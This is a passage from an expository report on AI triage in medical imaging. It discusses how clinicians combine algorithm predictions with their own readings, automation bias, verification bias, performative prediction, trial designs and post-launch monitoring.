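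A score can be much more informative than a flag. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the 4,055 flagged people have very high scores, and 60 of those 300 (20%) have cancer. Of the other 3,755, 35 have cancer, or 0.9%, which is slightly below the rate in the whole population. A clinician who knows only that a case is flagged would start from 2.3% for every flagged patient, which is far too low for the first group and more than double the actual rate for the second.

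### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it. When an algorithm and a radiologist analyse the same image, their findings are seldom independent in this way.

Suppose a white spot appears on the mammograms of 60% of women with cancer and 6% of women without it, and the algorithm flags exactly the women who have the spot. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a radiologist who sees the spot should raise her estimate of the probability of cancer from 1% to 9%. If she then treats the flag as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 10 again, she arrives at 50%. Her estimate should stay at 9%, because the flag only indicates the spot she has already seen.

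The correct multiplier for a flag is therefore

probability of a flag given disease and what the clinician has seen ÷ probability of a flag given no disease and what the clinician has seen.

For the radiologist looking at the spot, this equals 1. It is closer to the full likelihood ratio for an ophthalmologist who examines the eye directly, or for a doctor who has just heard about a symptom, because their evidence is not in the photograph. Hiding the score doesn't remove the problem, because a radiologist who knows that her patients are all referrals can start from their higher prevalence, find the spot that caused the referral and count it again at full strength.

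Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it makes withholding a prediction better than showing it. In their model, the benefit of showing a prediction is the value of the information it adds to the clinician's own, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The penalty depends on overlap, the share of the algorithm's information that the clinician already has.

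With low overlap, even a clinician who double-counts does better with the prediction. With moderate overlap, a weak algorithm makes the clinician's decisions worse, so a hospital should withhold its predictions until the algorithm is much stronger. With high overlap, showing the prediction is never the best choice. The hospital should let the clinician decide alone while the algorithm is weak, and let the algorithm decide once it is strong. These problems wouldn't arise for a clinician who applied Bayes' rule perfectly, because extra information can't make that clinician's decisions worse on average.

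Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an algorithm improves, as long as it draws on the same sources. A more accurate image program will still overlap with the radiologist, although its accuracy may eventually outweigh the penalty for overlap. When overlap is low, a prediction can be worth more to a clinician than it is on its own. If a disease is so rare that neither the bedside findings nor the algorithm's result would justify treatment alone, the two together might.

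### How radiologists use a good algorithm

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far professional radiologists depart from Bayes' rule. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. In some rounds the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and in others they also had the patient's clinical history, the algorithm's probability for each condition, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

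The algorithm ranked patients by risk better than 78% of the radiologists did, and a statistical combination of a radiologist's reading with the algorithm's prediction did better still. Showing radiologists the prediction did not improve their average accuracy, although it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the algorithm's by 18%. Their accuracy improved when the algorithm gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Clinical history, which the algorithm did not use, brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

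To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the equation

log of final odds = *b* × log of the prediction's likelihood ratio + *d* × log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading.

Bayes' rule requires both weights, *b* and *d*, to equal 1 and the likelihood ratio to account for what the radiologist has already seen. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the prediction as independent evidence. With *b* at 0.26, a flag that should multiply the odds by 2.4 multiplies them by only 1.25.

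Underweighting the prediction would do little damage on its own, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, only not far enough. But treating the prediction as independent evidence can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the algorithm puts it at 25%. Because 25% is well above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would go higher than 60%. But the algorithm analysed the same shadow and gave a much lower probability, so the radiologist should probably come down from 60%. For 22.5% of unassisted readings, treating the prediction as independent would shift the estimate in the opposite direction from the correct update, and in those cases showing the prediction reduced accuracy.

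The radiologists double-counted the X-ray evidence even though their instructions explained that the algorithm used only the X-ray and they had looked at 50 example patients with its predictions before they began. A cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The algorithm dates from 2019, so the effects may differ in size with current programs, but radiologists would be just as tempted to double-count with a newer program that reads the same X-ray.

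### Before or after a first reading

Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first piece of information one receives. A radiologist may anchor on either the prediction or their own reading of the image, depending on which comes first. If their own reading comes first, the prediction may have no effect.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found signs of both. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the program's results together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading, then saw the results and could revise it. Final readings matched the program on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. When the program flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

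These differences are modest, but the display's design allowed a sharper test. The program gave every finding a confidence score and added a red triangle at 60% or above. Scores of 58% and 62% are practically the same evidence, yet among radiologists who saw the results from the start, the share reporting a finding jumped from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it. Among those who had read the image first, it rose from 25% to 40%. The triangle evidently influenced radiologists beyond the score itself. The difference between the groups came mostly from findings that would not endanger the animal. Radiologists reported flagged critical findings at nearly the same rate whether they saw the results from the start or read the image first.

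Readers who saw the program's results first were slightly more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the findings where experts tend to agree, accuracy with a wrong result was 62% for these readers and 66% for the other group, a gap well within the margin of error for so few readers. Overall accuracy was 91% and 90% respectively, compared with 94% for the program alone.

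The radiologists who read first revised only 5% of the readings that disagreed with the program, and they called it useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the immediate group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the program. The extra step did not measurably lengthen the work, but individual speeds varied so much that a moderate delay could have gone unnoticed.

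Doctors solving written cases with a language model were much more willing to change their minds. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work on up to six cases based on real patients. A customised version of GPT-4 gave its diagnoses and next steps either before or after the clinicians gave theirs. It could also list where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's answers first and 82% when they saw them second. The initial answers of the second group, given without the model, averaged 75%.

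The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of ten points, so it cannot rule out a smaller one that would matter to patients. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on, the group who saw the model's output first scored 8.9% higher, a significant difference. Clinicians who saw the output second improved their score on these parts in 52 cases after seeing it, but lowered it in 12.

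Going second also affected the model. Clinicians in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, although the model was instructed to work independently of them. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The model's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them beforehand and in 3% when it had not. Some of the apparent agreement between doctor and model was therefore probably the model repeating what the clinician had entered. A program that only analyses images cannot do this, because it never receives the clinician's opinion.

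The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the radiologists kept their first answers and the doctors changed theirs. One likely reason is that the radiologists got a percentage and a triangle, while the doctors got an argument about their own reasoning and had to explicitly choose whether to keep or revise each answer.

### When the prediction is wrong

Order made a difference of a few percentage points in both experiments, but whether the prediction is correct can matter far more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The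 figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Correct suggestions helped the radiologists, which accounts for part of each gap, so the gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions.

An experiment on brain scans does include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. When using the program, they looked at the marks before the original images. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked places as certainly normal 63.3% of the time without the program and 23.3% of the time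 with it. Their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 without the program to 21 with it. The three most experienced readers rated these places as certainly normal equally often with and without the marks.

Yet the novices also gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. Every patient without an aneurysm in this set had a false mark, so the 66% applies only to healthy people whose scans the program had wrongly marked. In ordinary use most healthy scans would have no mark, and the loss would be smaller. Because the program had marked something on every scan, the experiment did not test how readers behave when it misses an aneurysm and marks nothing.

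In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 invented cases. Each report came with an estimated cancer risk that either fitted the case or was far too high or too low. When the estimate was wrong, the share of correct management decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy, fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct BI-RADS categories fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that drop was not statistically significant. A trainee could apparently describe a lesion correctly and still rely on the wrong estimate when deciding what to do about it.

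Nearly all of the decline was among trainees in their first three years, whose rate of correct management decisions fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. In malignant cases, where the wrong estimate was reassuring, the rate fell from 92% to 48%. Senior trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored about 90% either way. They also reported much less confidence in the wrong estimates than the juniors did.

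These results seem to contradict the finding that radiologists give predictions too little weight. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, lists both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, as risks of reading with AI. The same radiologist can show both. One who moves their estimate a quarter of the way towards every prediction gains too little from the good predictions and still loses accuracy on the bad ones.

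A steep fall in a reader's accuracy when the algorithm is wrong is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose a reader gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right, an algorithm gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 cases in every 100, and the algorithm will be right in 19 of these. A reader who has no other way to tell which of them is right should follow the algorithm every time. Her overall accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%, but her accuracy on the cases the algorithm gets wrong would fall from 80% to zero. To find out whether displaying the prediction does more good than harm, a hospital needs to compare aided and unaided readings on a set of cases with a realistic proportion of algorithm errors.

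### The prevalence effect

Triage changes the mix of cases that a clinician sees, and the mix alone can change how the clinician reads them. For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) assembled 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. Three breast radiologists, working in pairs, then read the assembled set and discussed anything suspicious together. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer but cleared only 67% of the healthy ones.

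Nobody had told the study radiologists how common cancer was in the set. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues infer that the radiologists gradually noticed its prevalence and, without meaning to, began to recall women on weaker signs. Bayes' rule supports this shift when prevalence rises. Other differences may also have contributed, since the original radiologists knew about earlier biopsies and symptoms, and a false alarm in a study does not lead to a needle biopsy.

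The three radiologists later reread the set with a program's results displayed. The program's threshold matched the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and seeing its results moved the radiologists back towards that standard. They found 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women, which put sensitivity at 75% and specificity at 86%. Nearly all the decisions they changed went from suspicious to normal. The display thus counteracted the effect of the set's mix of cases, and a hospital that measured only the final sensitivity could not have separated the two effects.

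In the screening example, triage raises prevalence from 1% to 2.3%, far below 50%, so the shift should be much smaller. It could still be useful, because clinicians who recall patients more readily could gain the extra sensitivity they need after triage, though with more false alarms. In San Francisco, women whose mammograms an algorithm had expedited were recalled more often, though their higher risk may explain this. Where clinicians also read the low-scoring cases, the danger is that they will miss disease in those cases because they expect to find nothing. Radiologists in the German screening study PRAIM spent less time on examinations that the program had tagged as normal.

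### From experiments to clinics

The prevalence effect is a reason for caution about reader experiments. Most use far more diseased cases than a clinic would see, which is likely to make readers more suspicious than they would be at work. Wrong predictions are also far more common in these experiments. Readers may grow wary when every second prediction is wrong, but may stop looking for errors when they meet only one a week. Radiologists using the lung-clot system rejected fewer of its positive findings in the second year than in the first, a change that an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce.

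Another weakness of written cases is that they present the relevant facts already gathered, whereas much of a doctor's skill lies in asking the right question or noticing something during the examination. An algorithm lacks the information a doctor gathers this way, so written cases probably exaggerate the overlap between doctor and machine. Everett and colleagues regard their results as a source of hypotheses to test with real patients. The chest X-ray experiment is closer to practice. Its participants worked remotely on real images, as many radiologists do, and were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients.

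Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark even if they doubted it, for fear of legal consequences. A flag stored in a patient's record may therefore influence clinicians more than the same flag in an experiment. Sánchez concludes that the existing studies can't establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. He classes the experiments on wrong suggestions as signals that need confirmation, and notes that doctors trained to use AI were still misled by bad advice.

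### Choosing what to show

Showing the score makes most sense when the clinician has evidence that the algorithm lacks. An ophthalmologist about to examine an eye, or an emergency doctor about to question a patient, can combine a probability with new findings without counting much of the same evidence twice. The number should be the actual frequency of disease at that score among the clinic's own patients, shown with a description of what the program analysed. It is best to leave out a red triangle at an arbitrary cut-off, because the veterinary radiologists responded so strongly to one. Junior trainees can gain the most from seeing a score but are the least able to reject a bad one, so a senior colleague should check their decisions after reassuring scores as well as worrying ones.

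Showing only the priority encourages clinicians to search the whole image, because it doesn't direct their eye to one part. But they can still tell that a case at the front of the queue was flagged, and they have to guess how likely disease is. In the invented example above, the same flag could mean a 20% or a 0.9% probability of disease. A service that chooses this option should at least tell clinicians how often patients at each priority level turn out to have the disease.

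There is surprisingly good evidence for hiding the prediction from clinicians. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide chest X-rays between the algorithm alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who can see the prediction. This division gave radiologists at most about half of the cases, and in most of those they did better without the prediction. Showing it to them would have been best far more often if they had combined the evidence correctly.

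A service can't fully hide a prediction it has used for routing. Even if nobody mentions the algorithm, clinicians will notice that disease has become more common among their patients, as the Swedish radiologists apparently did. Mixing in unflagged cases helps only a little. Adding 1,000 of them to the 4,055 flagged people in the screening example would lower prevalence from 2.3% to 1.9%, and the 1,000 extra examinations would find about one cancer. Hiding the prediction works better in worklist prioritisation, where clinicians read every case anyway, provided they can't infer a score from the order of the queue.

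When a radiologist reads the same image as the algorithm, the most defensible default is to reveal the prediction after the radiologist's first reading. This preserves one independent opinion and leaves a record of what clinicians conclude without help, which a hospital needs to learn where they outperform the algorithm. It is also workable on a large scale. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, read each mammogram first without the algorithm's marks and then with them.

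With this arrangement, readers may glance at the prediction and move on, as the veterinary radiologists mostly did. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking for a written reason, or a second radiologist's opinion, when a reader disagrees with a confident prediction about a critical finding. They suggested this for displays that show the prediction immediately, but it suits delayed displays at least as well. It would limit the extra work to cases where the reader and the program disagree. If the program is a language model, it should also produce its answer before anyone enters the clinician's answer.

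## Testing whether triage helps

After a service has chosen a referral rule and a display, it still has to find out whether its patients do better. It can't learn this from the program's accuracy on past cases, because doctors handled those cases without the program's predictions. Once the program is in use, its output affects who gets a definitive test, how soon they get it and what treatment follows, which changes the outcomes the service would use to judge the program.

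### Predictions that alter their own outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a forecast of light traffic on a road, which attracts drivers and fills the road. A forecast of rain is not performative because it has no effect on the rain.

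A self-fulfilling prediction makes the outcome it forecasts more likely. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

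With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |

A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, so the model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients have died.

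A self-defeating prediction can make a useful program look inaccurate. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a program that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 60%, and only 20 develop low blood pressure after treatment. The program would seem to have overestimated the risk threefold, and a hospital that judged it on accuracy might switch it off, even though its warnings helped doctors prevent 40 episodes.

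Whether a change in AUC indicates benefit or harm therefore depends on what doctors did before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting with two groups of patients who were all treated under the same policy before the model's launch. In this setting, a rise in AUC means harm if the hospital used to treat everybody and now treats only those with good prospects. If it used to treat nobody and now treats those at high risk, a rise also means harm and a fall means benefit. They also prove that if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after launch, either doctors treated everyone as before or the change in treatment had no effect.

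Retraining on the new records can make matters worse. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only above 10%. The patient dies without it. After retraining on several years of such deaths, the model gives the next patient a 0% chance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable outcomes to echo chambers, because the data that a model helps to produce always fit its predictions. The sepsis program might instead stop warning about the patients in question if retraining lowered its estimate of their risk to 20%, and the rate would then climb back towards 60%.

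Some of the patients denied ECMO would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that these cases matter too, because the prediction still changed how the patients died and so made it harder to learn from their deaths. In the records, a patient who was beyond help looks the same as one whom treatment would have saved.

Diagnosis differs from prognosis in that a flag can't cause the disease, such as breast cancer. But it can determine whether anyone looks for the cancer, and therefore whether the records contain it.

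### Disease that never enters the records

Suppose that 100 people in a screening service have a disease. The program flags 90, and further tests confirm all 90. Of the ten it misses, two later develop symptoms and get a diagnosis, while the other eight are never diagnosed. The service knows of 92 cases and calculates a sensitivity of 90 ÷ 92, or 98%, but the true figure is 90%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises because flagged cases get a definitive test more often than unflagged ones. A service can therefore report a higher sensitivity by following up unflagged people less thoroughly. If this one had traced neither of the two late cases, it would have calculated a sensitivity of 100%.

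The gap can be far wider in real data. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography program on the past examinations of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. Its sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that the original screening had found, but 54.1% when they added those found over the next 39 months, between rounds or at the next screening. Some of those later tumours were probably invisible or absent at the first examination, so the lower figure probably understates how well the program detects visible cancers. It is still the fairer figure to compare with the first human reader's sensitivity, which was 43.7% by the same measure.

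If a service tests a few of the unflagged patients, it can correct for the bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a study of 500 people, 100 of whom have an abnormal scan. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of them turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds five cancers. Counting just the people with biopsies gives a sensitivity of 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. The correction scales each group up to its full size:

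- abnormal scans: 50 ÷ 75 × 100 = about 67 cancers
- normal scans: 5 ÷ 40 × 400 = 50 cancers
- corrected sensitivity: 67 ÷ 117 = 57%.

The correction assumes that the 40 people are typical of the 400. If doctors chose them because they had symptoms, it overstates the number of missed cancers. A single biopsy result can also change the corrected sensitivity considerably, because a good screening program misses few cases. With two cancers among the 40 instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%.

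Giving the unflagged patients a weaker test creates a similar problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had an angiogram, the definitive test. For the other 74, the investigators relied on follow-up for signs of an embolism, which can miss a small clot that dissolves by itself.

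Randomisation partly solves this problem. Suppose a trial screens 50,000 people in each of two arms and finds 275 cancers in one and 250 in the other. If the arms have the same underlying prevalence, the first method is 1.1 times as sensitive as the second, even though nobody knows how many cancers either missed. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, warn that prevalence can differ between the arms when people know which test they will get. In a cervical screening trial, more women withdrew when the test required a clinician to take the sample, and women who avoid screening tend to be at higher risk. Patients who refuse to let an algorithm sort their scans could unbalance a triage trial in the same way.

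### What a simulation leaves out

A retrospective simulation applies a new rule to old records to find which cases the rule would have selected. It is cheap and can compare many thresholds on the same patients. Most of the evidence in breast screening comes from such simulations. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering about a million examinations and classes only two of the studies as prospective.

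A simulation's weakness is that it has to assume how clinicians would have behaved. Kelly and colleagues simulated a service in which Google's program replaced the second of two readers. In the simulation, cancer detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. In the NHS, however, cases on which the readers disagree go to arbitration, where further readers decide, and some centres arbitrate every proposed recall. The researchers could count the cancers that would reach arbitration, but they couldn't tell from the simulation what the arbitrators would decide.

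Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases from a sample of 50,000 women at two London centres. Before arbitration, the program was a second reader, as in the peer model, but the arbitrators could see its marks, so it also informed their judgement.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and the program |
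|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |

Nearly all of the gain disappeared, and what remained could be due to chance. The arbitrators had overruled the program on 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these women's tumours had originally been found only after the screening round. The arbitrators had some reason to overrule it, since the program had failed to mark the right place in 36 of the 84 women whose tumour location was on record. They also correctly dismissed about three-quarters of the program's false alarms. A hospital that had bought the program because of the simulation would have saved most of the reading time it expected to save, but would have detected almost none of the extra cancers.

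### Choosing a design

Each of the usual designs leaves something out:

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective simulation | Which cases a rule would have selected | How clinicians respond and what happens to patients |
| Paired reading of the same cases | Which method of reading finds more disease | What happens to someone whom triage alone would have sent home |
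| Randomisation by patient | The effect of the whole arrangement on patients | Effects that spill over from one patient to another |
| Randomisation by day | The effect on everyone in the queue | Slow changes in clinicians' skill and trust |
| Voluntary use | Results in ordinary practice | Whether the program or the clinicians' choice of cases made the difference |

In a paired study, such as the Spanish breast screening trial AITIC, both methods are used to read every examination. Differences between patients cancel out, so the study can be smaller. But if either method can trigger a recall, a patient missed by one may still be treated because of the other, which prevents the harm the miss would have caused. Paired studies therefore can't compare the methods' effects on deaths or late-stage cancers. They are also subject to verification bias because, as *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous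 tests* points out, people with normal results on both tests usually get only a less sensitive check.

Randomising patients, as MASAI did, lets a trial measure the full effects of each arrangement, but it works badly when patients share a queue. If a radiologist reads six scans an hour and a flagged scan jumps from tenth place to first, nine other patients each wait ten minutes longer. Some of them will be in the control group, and their longer waits make prioritisation look better than it is. The British chest X-ray trial LungIMPACT avoided this by switching prioritisation on for some days and off for others.

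Days are a less efficient unit, because patients seen on the same day share the same staff and the same backlog. The number of patients has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of patients per day and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of patients on the same day. With 30 patients a day and a correlation of only 0.02, the trial needs 58% more patients. A backlog can also carry over from one day to the next, which blurs the comparison.

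The largest trial of this type is EDITH, in NHS breast screening. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, the trial compares ordinary double reading with two alternatives, using a program as the second reader and using a program to triage. It randomises clinic days and will include 660,000 women, who can opt out, at about 30 centres. Every centre runs all three arms, so a difference between hospitals can't be mistaken for an effect of the program. But the same radiologists will work in all three arms, and if months of using the program make them worse at reading without it, results in the control arm will get worse too.

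A trial has to randomise clinicians or whole hospitals to detect such a change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing a hospital before and after launch is much weaker, because other policies and general trends change over the same period.

In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to open the program. Voluntary use like this shows what busy clinicians do with the program, but if they tend to open it for scans that already look suspicious, detection will be higher in the group read with the program even if it contributes nothing. Statistical adjustment can remove differences that the service recorded, but services seldom record a radiologist's first impression of a scan.

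### Separating routing from informing

A two-by-two trial can separate the effects of routing and informing by varying the order of the queue and the display independently. Worklist prioritisation suits this best, because clinicians read every case in all four groups. Suppose that the outcome is the share of patients with a lung clot who start treatment within two hours (the numbers are invented):

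| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queue | 50% | 54% |
| Flagged scans first | 62% | 70% |

Routing alone adds 12 percentage points and informing alone adds 4. Together they add 20, which is 4 more than their sum. That surplus is the interaction:

70 − 62 − 54 + 50 = 4.

An interaction could arise if a radiologist who opens a flagged scan early also finds the clot faster because a mark points to it. The interaction could also be negative, if radiologists who know why the scan is at the front rely on the mark and miss something else. The hospital should therefore measure accuracy as well as speed. If showing the prediction saved a few minutes but caused more false diagnoses, the hospital could keep the prioritised queue and stop showing the prediction.

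Routing should vary by day, because it affects everyone in the queue, while the display can vary from patient to patient within a day. Detecting an interaction between the two takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of routing of the same size.

The cell with routing on and the prediction hidden is the most likely to fail, because readers can infer from a scan's place in the queue that it was flagged. The trial could also move some randomly chosen unflagged scans forward and ask readers to guess which scans the program had flagged. If they guess no better than chance, the prediction stayed hidden.

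### Which outcomes to count

Report time is the easiest outcome to measure, but it is the weakest evidence that triage helps patients. Time to treatment is better evidence, because a faster report helps only if treatment also starts sooner. For a stroke or a lung clot, it may be nearly as informative as survival. In cancer screening, the earliest useful measures are the detection rate and the recall rate, which the University of Warwick lists as EDITH's primary outcomes. A higher detection rate doesn't necessarily mean that patients benefit, because some of the additional tumours would never have caused harm.

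Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are stronger evidence because there should be fewer of them if a program finds dangerous tumours earlier. The next measure is stage at diagnosis, best compared by the number of advanced cancers per 1,000 people screened. The *share* of cancers at an advanced stage can mislead, since it falls whenever a program finds many harmless early ones.

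Death from the disease is the most important outcome and the hardest to study. Suppose three in every 1,000 women die of breast cancer within ten years of screening, and triage would lower this by 5%. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about two million women in each arm. EDITH will follow its participants for another four years, which is long enough to count later cancers, but the trial is probably too short and too small to detect a difference in deaths. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, reports that no trial has mortality results yet.

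### After launch

Even a successful trial describes one program at one threshold, on the machines and patients of its time. Before any clinician used Google's program, Kelly and colleagues ran it silently at 12 London screening sites, on 9,266 examinations between November 2023 and February 2024. Its output had no influence on the women's care. The researchers had set its thresholds with records from around 2016, and within about two weeks it was clear that these no longer fitted:

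| | Program's recall rate | First human reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The new threshold met it at the first service but missed it badly at the second.

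The program could still tell cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 in both periods, but the distribution of its scores had shifted. One likely cause was a newer model of X-ray machine. In the older records, the program had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on that model, compared with 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor from the same manufacturer. The human readers had also begun recalling a smaller share of women, and the mix of patients had changed. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points to the danger of testing a program at one site with one machine, as most studies have done.

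The share of cases flagged gives the quickest warning of a problem because it can be calculated without waiting for diagnoses. In the 1,358 examinations at the first service before the change, the program made about 153 recalls, compared with the 88 or so expected from the retrospective study's 6.5% recall rate. That difference is far too large to be chance. Sensitivity takes much longer to check. The same service found only 23 cancers in the whole study, and Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, for each group of patients.

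A program can flag its usual share of people but pick the wrong ones, so the service has to check the people it ruled out. In the screening example with 10,000 people, triage left 5,945 unexamined, five of whom had cancer. If the service re-examined a random 600 of them, it would most likely find no cancer. But that result would also be compatible with a cancer rate of up to about 0.5%, which would mean 30 missed cancers among the 5,945 and a sensitivity of 76% instead of 95%. The service can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this. Linking everyone's records to a cancer registry adds the cases that surface later. Re-examinations should use a different test where possible, because a second look at the same image finds only what a person can see in it.

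Checking the program is harder when treatment can prevent the event it predicts, as with the sepsis warnings. If a hospital checks only untreated patients, it is checking mostly people with low predicted risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that ignoring this selection can set off false alarms about a program that works. It proposes judging the predictions among similar patients, adding up the discrepancies over time, and raising an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Doctors who trust the program too much can delay the alarm, probably because they leave few high-risk patients untreated. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes setting aside a batch of cases at regular intervals and intervening to test whether predictions are altering the outcomes they predict. In a hospital, this would be ethical only where doctors are truly unsure which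 course is better.

Recalibration can mean adjusting the threshold or retraining the program. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to deal with moderate drift, and retraining to be necessary after large changes in how the images are made. If recalls have risen because more women have cancer, raising the threshold to meet a target recall rate will miss some of those cancers. Prevalence did rise between the two periods in London. Before changing anything, a service should compare the program's recall rate with its readers' and check how many recalled women have cancer. Recalibration changes the referral rule and the number of missed cases, so the earlier trial's results may no longer apply.

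## Routing screening mammograms

Nearly all screening mammograms show healthy breasts. Most European programmes still use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, because one may see a cancer that the other missed. Triage could save much of this reading. Researchers in Sweden, Germany and Spain have tested three versions in working screening services, each handling low-risk cases differently: one radiologist reads them, two radiologists read them with a "normal" label in view, or nobody reads them.

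### Double reading and interval cancers

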